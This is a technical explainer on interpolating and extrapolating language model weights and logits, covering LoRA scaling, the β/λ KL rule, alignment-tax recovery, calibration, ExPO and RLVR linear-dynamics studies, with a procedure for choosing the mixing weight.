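Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction, the adapter, for each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so an original matrix W_ref becomes W_ref + BA after alignment. Averaging the two with weight λ on the aligned matrix gives W_ref + λBA, which is the same as scaling the adapter by λ. The factor λ should multiply only one of B and A, because halving both would leave a quarter of the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16,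 B and A together hold 0.8% as many numbers as W_ref. A server can keep them separate from W_ref and apply a different λ to each request with little overhead.

### When weight mixing matches logit mixing

The β/λ rule concerns probabilities, and says nothing about parameters. To see what averaging parameters does to the probabilities, let h(λ) be the logit of one token when the weights are λ of the way from the reference model to the aligned model. For a small change in the weights,

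h(λ) ≈ h(0) + λ h′(0) + ½λ² h″(0)

Logit mixing uses only the two ends of this path. Putting λ = 1 into the approximation to get h(1), we find

(1 − λ) h(0) + λ h(1) ≈ h(0) + λ h′(0) + ½λ h″(0)

The first two terms are the same, so the logit from weight mixing minus the logit from logit mixing is about

½ λ(λ − 1) h″(0)

Here h″(0) is the curvature of the logit along the path. If the logit changes linearly as the weights move, the curvature is zero and the two methods agree. They also agree if every token's logit has the same curvature, since adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output.

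For example, suppose a token's logit is the product of two weights in successive layers. Both weights are 1 in the reference model and 2 in the aligned model, so the logit rises from 1 to 4.

| λ | Mixed weights | Logit from weight mixing | Logit from logit mixing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.50 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.25 | 5.50 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | +2.00 |

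Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the difference between the methods is largest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 2 it is eight times as large and has the opposite sign, which is one reason to trust weight mixing more for interpolation than for extrapolation. If each weight had risen by only 0.1, the fine-tuning's effect on the logit would have been about 14 times smaller, but the difference between the methods would have been 100 times smaller.

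Even where the curvature is negligible, mixing weights only reproduces token-by-token logit mixing, which approximates the mixture over whole responses. Because of these two approximations, the λ a user chooses is only a rough guide to the effective KL coefficient of the weight average.

### Why the checkpoints need a common starting point

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a small network has two hidden units. The first responds to input P and raises the logit of token P, and the second does the same for Q. A second network has the two units in the opposite order and behaves identically. If the two networks' weights are averaged, each hidden unit responds to both P and Q at half strength and raises both logits by half as much. Given either input, the averaged network produces a logit of 0.5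 for both tokens, so its output no longer distinguishes P from Q.

Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so each unit keeps its role. Two checkpoints are linearly mode connected if performance does not collapse anywhere on the straight line between them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) cites Frankle et al. (2020) for the claim that fine-tuned models stay connected to their initialisation in this way. Models pretrained separately by different developers have no such connection, even with the same architecture and vocabulary. One could still mix their logits, but mixing their weights would probably produce nonsense.

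Interpolating between models that share a starting point will probably work well, but long training at a high learning rate can move the weights far enough for the approximation above to fail. Testing the midpoint is a quick check, because a barrier between the two models would most likely appear there.

### Weight mixing against logit mixing

Liu and colleagues also ran their MT-Bench test of Zephyr-7B with averaged weights. They concluded that weight mixing is feasible but comes with a performance penalty, and noted that earlier work on combining models trained for different rewards had found the same. They plot the scores but do not quantify the penalty. Cheng and colleagues also found a penalty in their image experiment, where averaging the weights of two models trained on different rewards gave much lower rewards than mixing their outputs.

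*Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reports the opposite result for writing style. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis trained pairs of LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B at the two extremes of five attributes, such as formal and informal or polite and impolite. They averaged each pair's corrections, BA, and generated continuations of 1,000 story prompts. A classifier scored the style of the continuations from 0 to 1. For comparison, they trained models on data that combined the two styles in the corresponding proportions. The weight-averaged models' scores differed from theirs by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.109 for DExperts, which adds the logit difference between the two style models to the base model's logits. Weight averaging was closer for four attributes and further off for humour.

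This comparison is weaker evidence for weight mixing than it seems. A model trained on a blend of two datasets should ideally learn the weighted average of their distributions, but mixing logits multiplies distributions, so it does not produce that target even in theory. The study also used no KL coefficient, and neither endpoint was a reference model. It does support the claim that style changes smoothly and predictably along the line between two adapters. It does not show whether a weight average behaves like a model retrained at β/λ, and neither does Liu and colleagues' comparison on Zephyr, which has no retrained model at each λ.

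### Recovering abilities lost in RLHF

Most studies of weight interpolation aim to restore abilities that fine-tuning weakened, a more practical goal than imitating a retrained model. RL from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model worse at things it could do before, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Moving the weights part of the way back to their values before RLHF may reduce this loss.

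In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on conversations to produce the reference model. For RLHF they mainly used rejection sampling, which repeatedly trains the model on the best of N responses it generates for each prompt. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

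Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with other methods, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training with LoRA, and penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. All of them reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. At a given level of reward, weight averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly every other method. They report that it also compared well with a KL penalty in PPO training, the setting it is meant to replace. On two of three benchmarks, it did better than replaying pretraining data during RLHF, even with up to four times as much replayed data as RLHF data.

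This is a trade-off between two measures, as the theory predicts. In an exact mixture with a fully trained model, expected reward cannot fall as λ rises, so no λ below 1 can score higher than the aligned model on the reward used to train it. Other measures can peak at any λ. Ramé and colleagues later developed WARP (2024), a training method that includes a step of interpolating towards the initialisation to trade off reward against KL divergence.

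One experiment by Lin and colleagues did not fit this pattern. They divided the model's 26 layers into thirds and averaged only one third at a time, leaving the rest at their aligned values. Averaging the layers nearest the input improved the reward and the other abilities. They suggest that these layers hold basic features shared by every task, such as representations of words, so combining two versions makes the features more robust. The rise in reward also implies that alignment had not maximized the model's reward.

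They then gave each third its own weight, choosing the three weights to maximise reward while holding their average fixed. On two public DPO models this improved everything they measured:

| Model | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
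| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Most of the gains are small, and those in common sense could easily be noise. The recommended average weight was 0.2, which the paper's formula applies to the aligned model. But a model that is four fifths reference would be unlikely to keep the full win rate, so anyone copying the setting would need to check which model the weight applies to. When layers have different weights, there is no single λ and therefore no effective KL coefficient.

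### Calibration and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. If a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets four right, its ECE on them is 0.5.

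Hu and colleagues measured calibration in the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They interpolated between each pretrained model and its released instruction-tuned version, so their λ weakens every stage of fine-tuning at once. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test covering many subjects, instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of every Gemma and Qwen model they tested, usually by a factor of more than five, while accuracy changed little. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy.

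The table gives their results for linear interpolation of Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length. The MATH column covers only that benchmark's hardest level.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 34.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 0.266 | 46.4% | 43.3% |
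| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.353 | 55.5% | 48.7% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.431 | 75.1% | 55.9% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

Only MMLU-Pro accuracy is better at the midpoint (λ = 0.5) than at both ends. Calibration error there is close to the average of the two models' errors, so it is better than the aligned model's but worse than the base model's. Instruction following is also near the average, 31 points below the aligned model. Hu and colleagues call the midpoint a "sweet spot", which it is for someone who wants answers to multiple-choice questions with well-calibrated probabilities. For a chat assistant, λ = 0.9 looks far better. Compared with the aligned model, it scored 2 points lower on IFEval and no lower on MATH, and it reduced the ECE by 0.10.

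But λ = 0.9 sharply lowered some scores for other models. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 71.4% to 56.8% on IFEval and from 49.0% to 35.8% on MATH with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. On Gemma, the two kinds of interpolation had given almost identical results. Hu and colleagues present Llama 3.1 8B at λ = 0.9 as a success because it matched the aligned model on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, with less than half the ECE, but its IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%.

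These jumps are suspiciously large for such a small step in λ. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose steadily from 32.1% at λ = 0 to 37.8% at λ = 0.9, then fell to 32.8% at λ = 1. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test, Gemma-3-12B's safety score barely changed between λ = 0.8 and 0.9 (58.1 and 58.2), then jumped to 86.4 at λ = 1. The path may bend sharply near λ = 1, or the released instruction-tuned models may have been prompted differently from the mixtures, for instance with a chat format. In that case, some mixtures would seem to beat the aligned model only because of the prompt. This doubt applies less to Gemma-3-12B's accuracy, because it peaks near λ = 0.4, above the reference model, and then declines gradually.

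Hu and colleagues found that the gain over the aligned model on MMLU-Pro grew with model size in the Gemma family, exceeding 4 points at 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the larger models, the best λ for GPQA and MMLU-Pro was about 0.4 to 0.5. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers to a question, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the reference model and 18.2 for the aligned model.

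Raising the temperature is a simpler remedy for overconfidence. It can correct the ECE, but it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions stays the same. Interpolation can change which answer ranks first. Hu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which instruction tuning pushes the weights into a narrow, overconfident minimum of the loss and interpolation moves them back towards a broader one. They acknowledge having no formal theory of why a mixture would be more accurate than both the base and the instruction-tuned model. *EpiCaR* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be better calibrated, uses the same interpolation as a baseline.

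### Diversity across repeated attempts

Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to find a correct answer over many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, model A reaches 94%, while model B stays at 50% because it keeps repeating the same answers.

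In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) observed a drift towards the second kind of model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 mathematics examples for ten epochs (passes over the data) and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell, and the solutions to each problem converged on a single line of reasoning.

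They averaged the last checkpoint equally with the one from the end of the first epoch. Of the two, the late checkpoint had the higher pass@1 and the early one had the higher pass@k, and the average beat both scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average was 5–7% better than the late checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many attempts. Averaging also improved both measures on AIME 2024 competition problems for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on general reasoning data.

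Raising the temperature did not achieve this. It made the answers more varied and improved pass@k, but it lowered pass@1, and pass@k never reached the level of the averaged model. Stopping training early had a similar trade-off. RL with GRPO also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged checkpoint than from either an early or a late one.

Both averaged checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning, so these results do not show that averaging an RL model with its reference would work as well. There is some theoretical reason to expect a benefit. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds the reference model gave them, whatever the value of λ. Dang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm, in a setting with several equally good choices. They also prove that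 without a KL penalty, both REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO end up making the same one of those choices every time.

Interpolation should therefore reduce a preference for one of several equally good answers. If the reference model splits its probability equally between two correct solutions and the aligned model splits it 99 to 1, a geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 splits it about 91 to 9. This reduction accounts for the recovery in diversity, but not for the higher pass@1, because λ = 0.5 also halves the effect of the real reward. The gain in pass@1, like the accuracy gain in Gemma, still has no proven explanation.

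### Length of reasoning

Developers often release a model that answers directly alongside a version that reasons at length first. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) interpolates between such pairs to get models that reason by intermediate amounts. Some mixtures were as accurate as the thinking model and more efficient. Reasoning ability emerged abruptly along the path, in what the study describes as a phase transition, much as Zhu and colleagues' mixed logits switched suddenly between long and short answers. The midpoint may therefore not halve the length of responses, and finding a λ that does requires measuring length at several values.

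*The Thinking Spectrum* proposes that a mixture resembles a checkpoint from partway through the training that turned the direct model into the thinking model. On this view, a mixture can use fewer tokens without losing accuracy because the thinking model was trained for longer than the benchmarks required, and interpolation returns it to the point where accuracy had levelled off. The β/λ rule instead compares the mixture with a model fully trained under a stronger penalty.

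The rollback explanation fits a case where the mixture only matches the better parent model with fewer resources. It fits Dang and colleagues' results less well, because their averaged model did better than any checkpoint they could have obtained by stopping early. If mixing were only a rollback, anyone who still had the intermediate checkpoints could do just as well by choosing one of them, but in the mathematics experiments averaging produced a model that did not occur at any point in the training run.

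## Extrapolating weights to strengthen fine-tuning

The formula for averaging weights also accepts a λ above 1. The user then continues along the straight line through the two checkpoints, past the aligned model:

new weights = aligned weights + α · (aligned weights − reference weights)

Here α is λ − 1. If a parameter is 0.20 in the reference model and 0.26 in the aligned model, α = 0.5 gives 0.29. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed this method for language models in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* and called it ExPO, for model extrapolation. They revised the paper as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), but the ExPO figures below come from the 2024 version.

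Zheng and colleagues noted that a model interpolated between an SFT checkpoint and its aligned version usually scores between the two. They then asked whether the aligned model might itself lie between the SFT checkpoint and a better model that nobody had trained, further along the same line. If the aligned model lies two thirds of the way to that better model, λ = 1.5 reaches it.

### The first-order argument

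Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences, and let Δ be the change in weights from the reference model to the aligned model, θ₁. For a small extra step,

Ω(θ₁ + αΔ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α · ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δ

Extrapolation helps if the last term is positive, meaning that Ω is still rising at the aligned model in the direction of training. The argument therefore depends on training having stopped short of the best point in that direction. Zheng and colleagues expect this because the KL penalty holds the model close to its starting point, and because the training signal is noisy, since it reaches the model only through labels or scores for sampled text.

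The KL penalty alone is reason to expect extrapolation to raise the training reward, because at the optimum a small further step away from the reference still gains β of reward per unit of divergence. But Ω represents what people want, and it may already be falling while the reward still rises.

The approximation also doesn't show how far to extrapolate. Suppose Ω follows a parabola along the line and peaks at λ = 1.25. The slope at λ = 1 is positive, but λ = 1.5 is only as good as the aligned model, and any larger λ is worse. A user who relied on the slope alone could easily overshoot.

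### Results on twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve openly available models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, whose developers had also released the SFT checkpoints. Some had been trained with DPO and others with RLHF. For each model, they tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 on instructions from the development set of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and kept the α whose responses a separate reward model scored highest on average. They then tested the models with the chosen α on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The table shows results for half of the models before and after extrapolation.

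| Model | λ | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-α | 1.3 | 6.7% → 10.6% | 10.0% → 13.6% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 1.1 | 10.2% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 14.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | 1.5 | 26.6% → 29.6% | 25.8% → 26.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 1.3 | 29.2% → 32.7% | 36.0% → 37.8% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.5 | 36.1% → 46.2% | 24.9% → 27.2% |
| Tulu 2 70B | 1.5 | 15.4% → 23.0% | 21.2% → 25.7% |

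Raw and length-controlled win rates rose for all twelve models. The largest raw gain was 10.1 points, for InternLM2-20B, and the largest length-controlled gain was 4.5 points, for Tulu 2 70B. On average, the raw gain was 4.4 points and the length-controlled gain was 2.1, so about half of the apparent improvement probably reflects longer answers. Controlling for length removed almost none of the gain for Zephyr-7B-α, but about three quarters of it for InternLM2-20B and Starling-7B-β. MT-Bench scores also rose for every model, by 0.66 for InternLM2-7B but by less than 0.1 for seven of the others.

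For seven of the twelve models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value tested. Their scores might have kept rising at larger values, so these results don't show where extrapolation stops helping.

Other abilities changed less predictably. TruthfulQA scores rose for all twelve models, but GSM8K scores rose for six and fell for six. The Llama 3 model's GSM8K score fell from 67.3 to 59.6, while the two Zephyr models' scores rose from 14.0 to 28.3 and from 11.4 to 27.3. The second increase is strange because λ was only 1.1, and Liu and colleagues had found that DPO training eliminated most of Zephyr's GSM8K score. Strengthening that training slightly should have lowered the score further. The score may depend on something fragile, such as how the model formats its final answer, so that a small change in the weights could raise or lower it.

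### Models trained on less data

In a more controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on different shares of the same 61,000 preference pairs. They kept β at 0.01 and chose α separately for each model, from a range suited to it.

| Share of data | Best λ | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 5.0% → 11.5% | 9.1% → 14.7% |
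| 10% | 9 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

After extrapolation, the model trained on a fifth of the data reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for the model trained on all of it without extrapolation. Extrapolating the fully trained model raised its win rate to 20.2%. The remaining gap of 1.1 points is small enough to be noise, but the model trained on less data still needed much less training.

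The best λ falls steadily as the amount of data grows, as one would expect if extrapolation makes up for training that stopped early. With very little data, however, the direction of extrapolation is poor. The 5% model's best score, reached at λ = 26, was still the lowest of the five.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak result at 40% to length. The preferred responses in the training data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer responses rather than better ones. When they extrapolated the 40% model even slightly, its responses became much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Training on the 20% subset for more epochs, or at a higher learning rate, had the same effect. The reward before extrapolation was somewhat higher than with the default settings, but the best reward after extrapolation was lower. An overtrained checkpoint is therefore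 a bad starting point, because extrapolation enlarges the bias already in its weight change.

### Was the choice of α fair?

ExPO needs no further training, but it uses the 1,000 development examples and a reward model to choose α. The models it was compared with used neither. Zheng and colleagues address this difference by training those models further on the development data, including its preference labels, which ExPO doesn't use. For the model trained on 20% of the data, this raised the average reward on the development instructions from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08. For the fully trained model, further training changed the reward from 5.66 to 5.64, while ExPO raised it to 5.81.

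This shows that the development labels were of little use as training data. The comparison still favours ExPO, because it uses the same score and instructions that ExPO used to choose α, whereas the further training did not optimise that score. A fairer baseline would also have used the reward model, for instance to choose among models trained at several values of β. The runs with other learning rates and numbers of epochs come closest to this, and none reached ExPO's best reward.

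Overfitting is unlikely to explain the gains, since α is a single number and AlpacaEval 2 uses different prompts and a different judge. But GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, so both the training data and the benchmark reflect its preferences. No human raters compared the extrapolated models with the originals.

### Which pairs of checkpoints work

ExPO's successes all came from pairs in which the aligned model had started from the reference model and then trained on preferences or rewards. Zheng and colleagues also tried four other kinds of pair, with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and none of them benefited:

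| Reference | Extrapolated model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | Its instruction-tuned version | Reward fell |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, from a different base | Model collapsed |
| OpenChat 3.5 | A separately trained version, from the same base | No improvement |
| Gemma 7B, after RLHF | Gemma 1.1 7B, after RLHF | No improvement |

For the first pair, they suggest that supervised fine-tuning does not optimise for human preference, so moving the weights further in its direction does not increase Ω. The size of the step may matter too. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights by one to two orders of magnitude more than RL did. The same α therefore moves the weights much further, which makes a first-order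 approximation less reliable.

Models built on different bases lack the mode connectivity that any weight mixing needs, which accounts for the collapse of the second pair. The last two pairs are less obvious, since the newer model in each can be better than the older one. Suppose that both started from the same weights and that training added Δ₁ to the newer model and Δ₂ to the older one. Extrapolating from the older through the newer gives

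starting weights + (1 + α)Δ₁ − αΔ₂

The formula preserves what the two training runs have in common but subtracts anything useful that only the older run learned. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. Ω may peak between the older and newer models and already be falling at the newer one.

Developers of well-known models often don't release the SFT checkpoint, and the pretrained base model can't be used in its place. Zheng and colleagues therefore could not test ExPO on Llama 2, Llama 3's official chat models or Qwen.

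### Straight lines in reinforcement learning

If ExPO works by completing unfinished training, it should work best when training moves the weights in a steady direction. Three studies have looked for such regularity in RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a fixed rule sets the reward.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's values over training. They did the same for the log-probability the model gave each token in a fixed set of solutions, measured at each checkpoint. R² measures the fit and equals 1 when all the points lie on the line. Across twelve RL runs, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 for weights and between 0.73 and 0.84 for token log-probabilities. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but"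 rose steadily, while those of many tokens in routine calculations hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues report a median R² of only 0.43 for the weights in supervised fine-tuning. That run used a different dataset and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the RL runs, so the comparison alone can't show that RL is responsible. In a more informative follow-up experiment, they randomly reversed the sign of the loss for some tokens during supervised fine-tuning. The median R² rose to 0.58, but too much of this noise lowered it again.

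They conclude that noise in the reward makes the path straight. RLVR usually gives every token in a response the same credit, even though failed solutions can contain correct steps and successful ones can contain mistakes. Averaged over many samples, these errors in credit cancel, leaving a push towards patterns common in successful responses. They prove that the gradient keeps nearly the same direction throughout training if the weights stay close to where they began and clipping and the KL penalty are left out.

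Changing the weights linearly does not necessarily change the outputs linearly, because weight mixing differs from logit mixing by a second-order error. In the layer that Wang and colleagues examined, the second-order term was very small, so the two kinds of mixing should give similar outputs over an RLVR run.

Cai and colleagues also split the change in each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. They kept only the largest term for each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. This recovered about 99% of the RL-trained models' reasoning performance on average, but it did not work for supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

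In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best describes its movement over training, and measured how far the matrix had moved along it at each step. For most matrices, a straight line fit this distance against the training step with an R² above 0.98. Individual weights fit a line less well, probably because their random fluctuations do not average out.

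### How far ahead the line predicts

All three groups used the early part of a training run to predict a later model. Wang and colleagues drew a line through two checkpoints of DeepScaleR, the mathematics model that Zhu and colleagues used for distillation. When the line was extended from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about step 900, which is λ = 3 with the step-300 model as the aligned one, and then fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows in proportion to λ.

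Cai and colleagues' AlphaRL relates the rank-1 weight changes at early checkpoints to their accuracy, then solves for the change that should match the accuracy of full training. They report that it reaches more than 96% of final performance after 40% of the training steps. But the model already has most of its final score by then, so a stricter measure is the share of the remaining gap that AlphaRL closes. The table gives average accuracy over six tests for Qwen3-8B, trained with three RL algorithms.

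| Algorithm | At 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Fully trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 | 47% |

When applied after 10% of training, the method closed between a third and a half of the gap. It also defines its target relative to the fully trained model, so a user who has not finished training must guess what accuracy to aim for.

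Wei and colleagues make the boldest claim. Their method, RELEX, extends the fitted line for each matrix, and they report continued improvement when it predicts step 1,000 from the first 50 steps. They couldn't check that prediction against a real checkpoint because they trained the models for only 500 steps, by which time accuracy had levelled off. Within the 500 steps, they compared RELEX with earlier methods that had access to the first 15% of training, or 20% for the largest model. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

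| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.1 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| Logit extrapolation | 25.0 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| AlphaRL | 26.3 | 36.6 | 41.5 |
| ExPO | 27.2 | 39.8 | 41.7 |
| Weight extrapolation from two checkpoints | 28.3 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| RELEX | 30.0 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| Full RL | 28.4 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

None of the four earlier methods matched full RL on average, though weight extrapolation came within 0.1 points on the smallest model. RELEX slightly exceeded full RL on two models and fell slightly short on the third. It probably outperforms two-point extrapolation because it uses every checkpoint in the window. Extrapolating a line through two checkpoints multiplies the random error in the later one by λ, while fitting a line to many checkpoints averages out much of the error.

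The table omits the unextrapolated checkpoint at 15% of training, so it is hard to see how much extrapolation added, but a separate test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model gives some idea. RELEX used the first 75 steps to predict a model for step 100, which scored 67.8% on the MATH benchmark, and one for step 500, which scored 71.6%. ExPO, AlphaRL and logit extrapolation scored between 64.9% and 67.7%, no better than RELEX's prediction only 25 steps ahead. In the same test, replacing the line with a polynomial, which can fit the observed steps well and still diverge soon after them, reduced accuracy to 17.8% at step 200 and almost zero by step 300.

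### Can extrapolation beat continued training?

Wang and colleagues report that logit extrapolation outperformed the standard RL model, with an accuracy of 44.6% compared with 41.9% on AIME 2024, and 89.0% compared with 88.0% on MATH-500. They suggest that the extrapolated model continues the steady improvement of early training without the damage that can occur late in a run, when outputs become less varied. In their experiments, the weights stopped changing linearly at about that point.

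Wei and colleagues found a less favourable result for logit extrapolation, but they used different models and only the start of each run, so the findings do not directly conflict. Wang and colleagues' own figures are also a reason for caution. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they report an improvement from 17.9% to 19.8%, but in their other experiment standard RL scored 27.1% after 200 steps. Either the two evaluations differ, or the extrapolated model was much worse at programming than an early checkpoint.

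Alternating extrapolation with real training, which Wang and colleagues call periodic re-grounding, is safer because each new stretch of training corrects the direction. By alternating 20 RL steps with 100 extrapolated ones, they passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps. Standard RL needed 1,100, which gives their headline speedup of 6.1 times. To reach 40%, they used a more cautious schedule of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps, which needed 900 real steps and was only 1.6 times faster than standard RL. Raising the learning rate tenfold instead lowered accuracy from 42% to 32%, because larger steps also amplify the noise in each update.

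### A later checkpoint or a weaker penalty?

Predicting a later checkpoint is different from lowering the KL coefficient β, although the formula is the same. More training at a fixed β brings a model closer to the optimum for that β, while lowering β moves the optimum itself further from the reference model.

If the reference model gives two answers to a prompt equal probability and the better one earns 1 more unit of reward, the optimum at β = 0.5 has log odds of 1/0.5 = 2 in favour of the better answer, a probability of 0.88. If training stops a quarter of the way there, at log odds of 0.5, mixing the logits at λ = 4 raises the log odds to 2, which only completes the training at the original β. The β/λ rule would give an effective coefficient of 0.125, whose optimum has log odds of 8. To match even β = 0.25, the user would need λ = 8.

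In general, if training has covered a fraction f of the distance to the optimum, the effective coefficient for the training reward is β/(λf), which reduces to the usual β/λ when f = 1. The DPO model trained on 5% of the data did best with λ = 26, but most of that λ probably made up for a very small f, so the result does not imply that the ideal β was 0.01/26, or about 0.0004. In a real model, f also differs between prompts and behaviours. Extrapolation can strengthen behaviours that training has begun to teach, but it cannot add those that would have emerged only later in training.

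Zheng and colleagues did not compare ExPO with models retrained at β/λ, so its gains are not evidence for the rule. When Cai and colleagues varied the size of the rank-1 change in fully trained models, performance peaked at about 0.7 times the full size, so extrapolating beyond the full size offered no gain.

Much of RLVR is done without a KL penalty, so there is no KL coefficient to lower. Wang and colleagues used none in their training runs. They also recommend taking the first of the two checkpoints from 20% to 30% of the way through the available training, to skip the unstable early steps, so the "reference" in their formula need not be the model before RL. λ then measures training time. With checkpoints at steps 100 and 300, λ = 4 gives a forecast of the model at step 900.

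## Choosing the mixing weight and detecting excess

The effective KL coefficient β/λ gives only a nominal alignment strength, so a user has to find a good λ by testing outputs. Judging those outputs by the reward used to train the model is risky, because that reward often keeps rising after the outputs start to get worse.

### The procedure

1. Choose a target measure, normally the training reward or something close to it, and at least one measure that played no part in training. If one judge model supplied the reward, the untrained measure should come from people, a different judge or an automatic test of correctness. Record response length as well.
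2. Set aside two groups of prompts that training did not use, one for the sweep and one for the final check.
3. Generate responses to the first group at values of λ on both sides of 1, such as 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2. Keep the temperature and all other settings fixed.
4. Compute the measures at each λ and estimate the mixture's KL divergence from the reference model.
5. Plot the measures against the KL divergence and take the λ where the untrained measure peaks. If the peak is at the largest λ, extend the sweep.
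6. Ask people or an independent judge to compare this mixture with the aligned model on the second group of prompts, without knowing which is which.
7. Serve the mixture, or retrain at β/λ and test the retrained model in the same way.

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the sweep can't distinguish values of λ whose scores differ by a point or two. The winning λ's score is also partly due to luck, so the final check needs new prompts. If several values are nearly tied, the one with the lowest KL divergence is the safer choice because it changes the model's behaviour least.

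Serving the mixture preserves the behaviour the user tested. Retraining gives a model that needs less compute to run, but it may behave differently. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, for example, halving β had a much smaller effect than doubling λ.

### Estimating the KL divergence of a mixture

When a user mixes logits, both models' next-token distributions are available at every step. For each sampled token, the log ratio of mixed to reference probability is

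log( p_mix / p_ref ) = λ · log( p_aligned / p_ref ) − log Z

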